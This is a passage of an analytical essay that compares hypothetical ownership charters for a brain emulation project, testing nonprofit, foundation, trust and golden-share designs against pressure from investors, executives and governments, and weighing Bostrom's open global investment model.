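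Rich clients have begun to set up such trusts for their own revival. Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* describes a man who plans to put $100,000 into one after spending a year looking for a model that might last for centuries. But Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, points out that the rule against perpetuities could void some of these gifts, because nobody can promise that doctors will attempt a revival within the rule's time limit.

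### When the people affected can speak

In its agreement, Alcor says it will act for its patients until they are conscious, functional and able to act for themselves. A frozen patient may never reach that point, but an emulation might reach it the day someone starts it, and could then tell a judge what it wanted, if the judge would hear it. This makes emulated people easier to represent than Alcor's patients, but also gives whoever controls the project a reason to keep them away from judges.

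A project that followed Shulman's methods would copy only people who were willing to work and be deleted. The copies might sincerely say they had no complaint, but this would be weak evidence that the project treated them well, because it had rejected everyone likely to complain. If one copy did sue, the project could start a thousand contented copies of the same person to testify against the one that sued. It could also delete that copy when its task ended, perhaps before a court had considered the case.

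An outside enforcer like Dedon's protector would avoid some of these problems because he would not depend on any one copy staying alive or willing to complain. He would still need his own money, the right to inspect the machines, and a way to stop a deletion within minutes.

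## Ownership charters for an emulation project, tested against investors, executives and states

No brain emulation project appears to have published an ownership charter. Eon Systems' job advertisement *Neuroscience Functional Recording Lead* (2025) gives the company's mission as the "safe and scalable development of brain emulation technology", which does not specify who elects its directors. The Carboncopies Foundation's ethical framework sets out principles for running a project, covering the moral status of emulations, fair access and oversight, but has no rules on ownership.

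The charters below are therefore hypothetical. They apply clauses from the companies in earlier sections to one imaginary project, which needs $20 billion over ten years. Its charter forbids it to make any copy work against its will, and its investors could earn far more if that clause were removed.

### Five candidate charters

A nonprofit parent would start with every ordinary share and elect the whole board. Its main clause would be an asset lock, which reserves the charity's property for its purpose. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* reports that OpenAI's 2015 certificate "irrevocably dedicated" the charity's property to safe AI research and barred any private person from benefiting from its income or assets. An emulation charity could apply the same clause to its templates. An asset lock stops a charity from giving its property away but still lets it sell shares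 at a fair price, and OpenAI's charity created a company for outside investors within four years. The parent's main weakness is that its share of the vote falls each time the company sells shares.

A foundation might own a third of the project's capital, in shares that carry ten votes each. If every other share carried one vote, the foundation would have 83 per cent of the votes. The charter would forbid it to sell those shares without a public authority's consent, and would require it to invest part of its dividends outside the project. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025) argues that a shared purpose can motivate managers and staff in place of supervision by shareholders, and can make an enterprise more stable, which is a reason to expect such an owner to do well.

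The foundation would need the project's profits but would sometimes have to refuse income. Eldar and Orberg (2025), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, distinguish companies that a nonprofit controls for income from companies that it controls to advance a social mission, and Fried and Reiter use this distinction. Novo Nordisk and Hershey earn income for good causes. If an emulation project's foundation likewise spent its dividends on hospitals, it would have a reason to put more copies to work, because each one would pay for more patients' care.

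A purpose trust could separate votes from profits completely by holding all the voting shares with no claim on profits, while investors buy non-voting shares. The trust could never sell its shares, and an outside enforcer could sue the trustees. But perhaps five trustees would control the templates, with only the enforcer to check them. The project may also be hard to fund, since Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will again choose guardians whom investors cannot remove.

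Investors might prefer a trust that elects only part of the board, say four of seven directors. The trust would have no claim on profits, as in the design that Morley and colleagues describe for Anthropic. But a one-seat majority is fragile. Fried and Reiter found that, under Anthropic's charter before its public offering, matters listed in an unpublished agreement could need approval from a director elected by investors or from at least 61 per cent of the directors. Four of seven is 57 per cent, so the trust's directors might have been able to block a decision on those matters but not make one alone.

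The last candidate is an ordinary company with a state golden share. Investors would receive the profits and elect the board, while a minister could veto a foreign takeover, the export of a template or a change of purpose. This charter's weakest point is that it names no one to protect the project from the government.

### How each sale of shares weakens a nonprofit parent

Suppose the nonprofit starts out owning the whole company, and in each funding round the company issues new shares that give the buyers a fifth of it. Each round leaves existing shareholders with four-fifths of their previous percentage, so after *n* rounds the nonprofit owns 0.8ⁿ of the company.

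| Rounds | Nonprofit's share | What it can do if all other shareholders oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | Elect the board |
| 4 | 41% | Block a change that needs a two-thirds vote |
| 5 | 33% (just under a third) | Neither |
| 8 | 17% | Neither |

The nonprofit might keep control in practice after the fourth round. If holders of 30 per cent of the other shares did not vote, its 41 per cent would be almost half of the votes cast. But a few large funds would probably own most of an emulation company's other shares, and they would vote. One very large round could also dilute the nonprofit as much as several smaller ones. If the company was worth $10 billion and then raised $20 billion at once, the buyers would own two-thirds of it.

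A separate class of shares with the right to elect directors, like OpenAI's Class N stock, would be as strong after eight funding rounds as at the start, because new shares would not dilute that right. However, the holder could still sell or surrender it. If the project had six months of cash left, investors might offer $5 billion on condition that the nonprofit exchange its special class for a veto over a sale of the company. The nonprofit's directors could conclude, perhaps correctly, that saving the project from bankruptcy justified accepting weaker control.

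### Three attacks on each charter

The table gives the likely result when investors withhold money, executives fill the guardian's seats, or a government demands the templates.

| Charter | Investors withhold money | Executives fill the seats | Government demands the templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit parent | Can refuse until the cash runs out or dilution removes its votes | Exposed, because its board picks its own successors | Can sue, perhaps with a state attorney general's support |
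| Foundation with a large stake | Can refuse for as long as its reserves last | Employee seats help, unless copies can vote for them | Can afford a long lawsuit |
| Purpose trust with all the votes | Can refuse but has no money | Depends on who appoints the trustees | The enforcer may be able to sue if the trustees won't |
| Trust electing part of the board | Can refuse, but investors may block other funding | One disloyal director may be enough | Directors may split over whether to resist |
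| State golden share | The minister can refuse, or trade consent for favours | Executives must win over officials instead | Little protection |

**Investors withhold the next round.** Suppose the project spends $2 billion a year, has $1 billion left, and its investors refuse to buy more shares until it deletes the clause about unwilling copies. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) studies structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Fried and Reiter cite Weiss's work for the point that funds that invest in stages can use each stage to make a company give safety lower priority.

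The foundation has the best chance of surviving if investors refuse to buy more shares. It has $6 billion invested outside the project, which could pay for three years of work while it looked for other backers. A new foundation would have no such reserve, because nearly all its wealth would be shares in the project, and their price would fall as soon as investors refused to buy more. Where a trust elects only part of the board, a director chosen by the investors might also be able to veto a loan from another lender. A minister with a golden share could offer public money, but the project would then depend on the government for both consent and money.

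None of the five charters covers what happens if the project refuses and goes bankrupt. If the law treated templates as property, creditors could ask a court to sell them, and the project's charter would not bind the buyer. An investor who could not change the company's purpose might therefore prefer to let it fail and then buy the templates.

**Executives fill the guardian's seats.** They can do this without threatening anyone. The guardian has five trustees on staggered five-year terms, so one seat comes up each year. When the trustees look for someone who understands emulation, the chief executive suggests a former colleague. The field is so small that many qualified candidates will have worked for the project or hope to. By the third appointment the executives have a friendly majority, which can choose the other two trustees without further suggestions.

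An attorney general or enforcer would struggle to stop this, because appointing a sympathetic expert is lawful. Employee seats are a better defence as long as the employees are independent people. If copies could vote, the executives could supply the voters as well as the candidates, and perhaps even the trustee. *Legal Personhood*, a post about the legal status of digital minds, predicts that each American state will decide for itself whether such minds may sit on company boards.

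The golden share's one advantage here is that executives can't appoint a government minister, though they can still hire the minister's officials. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that American defence contractors protect themselves with lobbying, jobs for former officials and factories in politically important districts.

**A government demands the templates.** Bostrom also lists the tools the American government uses on those contractors. It decides who gets a security clearance, places its own staff in their plants and restricts foreign shareholders. Under the Defense Production Act, it can make a company disclose what it can produce and fill the government's orders first. No court has decided whether a template would count as a product, a record or a person under such a law.

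A federal order would apply to the directors no matter who appointed them, and they would break the law by ignoring a valid one. The charters differ mainly in who could challenge the order. A foundation could pay lawyers for years. California's attorney general might support a nonprofit against a federal demand, since the two governments often disagree. A broad golden share, like the one in U.S. Steel, would make the project more vulnerable to federal pressure.

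An emulation project would also have fewer political allies than an aircraft manufacturer. Bostrom expects AI companies to employ few people for their size and perhaps to be blamed for lost jobs. The same would be true of a company whose product was copies of workers.

### The strongest combination

Each of the five charters has at least one clause worth keeping, and a project could combine them.

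The charter would first separate votes from profits. A purpose trust would hold a class of shares that carries no economic rights but elects five of the seven directors, whom only the trust could remove. Five of seven is 71 per cent, enough to pass both a 61 per cent and a two-thirds threshold, and the trust would keep its majority if one of its directors defected. Investors would hold nearly all the economic rights and elect the other two directors, who could warn them early about bad management.

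Five outside bodies, perhaps a medical charity, a university, a scientific society, a human rights organisation and a patients' group, would each appoint one trustee. None of these bodies could take money from the project. Terms would be staggered and not renewable. Staggering alone only delays executives who want to control the trustees, as the earlier example shows. Under this charter, they would have to influence three separate organisations as well as wait for three vacancies to gain a majority. Neuromatch's *Governance* describes a neuroscience nonprofit that already staggers terms and limits their number so that its board changes often. If an appointing body closed or merged with another, the remaining four would choose a replacement.

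An independent foundation would hold a private golden share, with no right to vote for directors or receive dividends. The foundation would have to consent to any change of purpose, sale of the company, loan secured on templates, or surrender of the trust's rights. This requirement counters the investors' offer of $5 billion for the special class, because trustees who cannot give up their control alone are harder to frighten into doing so, and investors who know this have less reason to try. Rewriting the purpose would require at least four of the five trustees and a majority of the foundation's board.

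The templates would belong to a second trust, which would license them to the company. If the company failed, its creditors could claim its scanners and cash but not the templates. Alcor's separate trust for its patients' money is a modest precedent. A court might still ignore the separation if the company had treated the templates as its own, so the second trust would need its own staff, keys and accounts.

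A reserve fund would give all these people time to refuse. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend reliable long-term funding for emulation on scientific grounds, and it would also help governance. The charter could require the project to set aside a fifth of every funding round until the reserve covered two years of spending. A project that spent $1 billion a year could fill its reserve from two rounds of $5 billion each. Two years is slightly longer than Ben & Jerry's directors waited for a ruling on who could sue. The trustees would hold the reserve, so executives could not spend it without permission.

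The emulated people would have their own enforcer, whom only a court could appoint or dismiss. The enforcer would have a separate budget, the right to inspect the machines and talk privately to any copy, and the power to suspend a deletion for 24 hours while a judge considered it. To avoid the trouble Ben & Jerry's directors had in court, the charter must say plainly that the enforcer can sue the company and the trustees in his or her own name.

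The enforcer would need rules to enforce, and few exist. *Digital minds governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the study of how to govern possible digital minds barely exists as a field. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) asks whether researchers may end an emulation that stops working because it no longer sees the value of the project, and whether an emulation must honour a contract that only the original person signed. The charter could answer no to both. Someone who agrees to a scan can't reasonably commit a thousand future people to lifelong work.

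Finally, the host government could have a narrow veto over foreign takeovers and the export of templates. The veto would follow the Belgian model, with 30 days to object, written reasons and a right of appeal. In the United States the veto would add little, because the government can already block foreign purchases. Its main use would be as a counteroffer to a government that asked for a golden share like the one in U.S. Steel.

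### Where these clauses conflict

The foundation's veto protects bad clauses as well as good ones. The founders would have to write the rule about unwilling copies before anyone had met an emulation. If copies often changed their minds, or if two copies of one person disagreed about what that person had wanted, the rule might need rewriting, and a cautious foundation could block the change for years.

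Fried and Reiter would let a large majority of investors remove the guardians. They argue that investors would be unlikely to use this power when humanity was truly in danger, partly because they would fear public criticism and government intervention. That may be right about dangers to everyone, including the investors, but it is less reassuring about harm to emulated people, whom investors might not regard as people. Letting a court remove trustees for serious misconduct seems safer, although the court could not remove trustees who were merely foolish.

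Protecting emulated people also weakens security, because an enforcer who can inspect every machine is one more person a thief could bribe or impersonate. If the government then required a security clearance for anyone near the templates, it could indirectly choose the enforcer by refusing clearance to everyone it disliked.

The outside trustees would be independent partly because they came from elsewhere, but for the same reason they would know less about the project than the executives. Five-year terms would remove them just as they began to understand the work. Longer terms would give them more time to learn, but would also give the executives more time to befriend them, which could make them less independent.

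An amendment that needs several bodies' consent is slow by design, but emulations could run much faster than the people supervising them. The enforcer's power to suspend deletions is the only quick remedy in the charter. Extending that power to every decision would let one person stop the whole project.

These charter terms cost money. A project that sets aside a fifth of a round must raise $5 billion to spend $4 billion, and investors who get only two of seven board seats will probably pay less per share. A rival with an ordinary charter could afford more scanners. If the rival finished first, the careful project's charter would protect only the people inside that project.

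### The case for an ordinary company with many owners

Bostrom would be sceptical of such novel charters. His 2025 proposal, "open global investment", would leave AGI development to ordinary companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy. Each company would obey its host government's safety rules, and in return the government would promise not to nationalise it or tax it punitively. Any one country might own up to, say, 20 per cent. In a preface for the website LessWrong, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold it with very high conviction.

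Bostrom's first argument is that property rights are old and well tested. Judges, investors and governments know what a share is, and they have strong reasons to keep the system working. The combined charter above has two trusts, a foundation, an enforcer and five appointing bodies, and nobody knows how a court would treat them in an emergency. He thinks governance will come under the most strain when the technology advances fastest, which is a bad time to discover a flaw in a new institution.

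Wide ownership also gives more people a reason to defend the project. Mining companies in countries with unreliable courts sometimes bring in prominent local families as co-investors, so that the government would hurt its own elite by seizing the mine. If senators, pension funds and foreign governments all owned shares in an emulation project, many of them would oppose a seizure. Foreign governments that could buy a share of the profits, and some votes, might feel less need to race against the project or sabotage it.

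Bostrom also argues, on grounds of fairness, that public ownership by one rich country could be less equal than ownership through the stock market. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. It would be about 0.96 if every American had an equal stake in a nationalised project and nobody else had any.

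This case is stronger because Bostrom does not insist on one vote per share. He allows public benefit corporations, charitable shareholders and stronger boards. His illustration has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and he suggests that the 1,000-vote shares might go to founders and other key parties. If founders held 1 per cent of the company's shares, all in that class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widespread, but with votes weighted this way, a small group could easily capture even an "ordinary" company.

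For emulation, the most serious objection is that the workers are also the product. If 100 million people owned shares in a project that profited from unpaid copies, each would have a small financial reason to oppose legal rights for those copies. Bostrom raises a related problem when he explains why AI companies have stayed private. He asks how a chief executive would tell stock market analysts that the company had given up billions of dollars because its models had a 40 per cent chance of being conscious. An emulation company would have to explain such decisions more often, and the minds involved would have a much stronger claim to being conscious.

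*Open Global Investment*, an explainer on LessWrong, collects other criticisms. Wei Dai argues that the model would reward laboratory leaders and early investors for increasing the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom replies that current law doesn't tax people for increasing that risk, and that it might be wrong to punish them afterwards for following the incentives they had. His reply is a fair defence of past investors, but it gives little reason to offer future investors the same reward.

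Some benefits of Bostrom's proposal do not require its voting rules. Under the combined charter, the project could sell profit shares worldwide, with a limit for each country, and leave the votes with the trust. Pension funds that held shares would lose money if a government seized the project, so they would still have a reason to object. But foreign governments would find this offer less attractive than Bostrom's, which is meant to give them influence over the technology as well as dividends.

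### Whether a charter can bind a state

A harder objection to Bostrom's company and every charter above is that the state can override them. The legislature can change the law that recognises a company, and the police can enter its building whatever its articles of association say. Critics of open global investment doubt that even the United States could credibly promise not to seize a successful AI company. Bostrom answers that this affects the model's chances of adoption, not whether it is desirable, and that investors still trust American promises enough to buy American bonds. But a government might gain far more by seizing ten thousand copies of its best weapons designer than by cheating its bondholders.

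Bostrom proposes some physical obstacles. A company could keep data centres and intellectual property abroad, so that no government could seize everything. It could also build machines that stop unless enough countries keep sending them signed messages. If nine countries held keys and the machines needed messages from at least four, it would take six countries staying silent to stop them.

This would work less well for emulations than for a data centre full of AI models. Stopping the machines would also stop the people running on them, and might kill them if nobody had saved their current state. It would not protect the templates, because a government with an unlocked copy could run it on its own computers. Splitting the templates' decryption keys among several countries would be more useful, as long as no single site ever held an unlocked copy. Storing whole templates abroad might only give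 more governments the chance to take them.

If a charter can't restrain the leading state, a treaty might. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws on Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built a satellite communications network. Member countries held shares and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The paper's author thinks most of the benefit would come from a project that had a monopoly on AGI and made it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Bostrom objects that treaties take too long, and he considers his own model most attractive if AGI is close. His objection has less force for human emulation if it is still more than 20 years away, as Schons expects, although AI could bring the date forward.

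No charter can bind a government that is willing to use force openly, but many governments would rather not do so. During the Second World War, the United States kept the atomic bomb project so secret that Harry Truman, the vice president, did not know about it until he became president. A government that wanted to obtain templates that secretly would need the directors, the key holders and the enforcer to cooperate and stay quiet. The combined charter would spread those roles among people with different employers and give at least one of them the money and the right to go to court.
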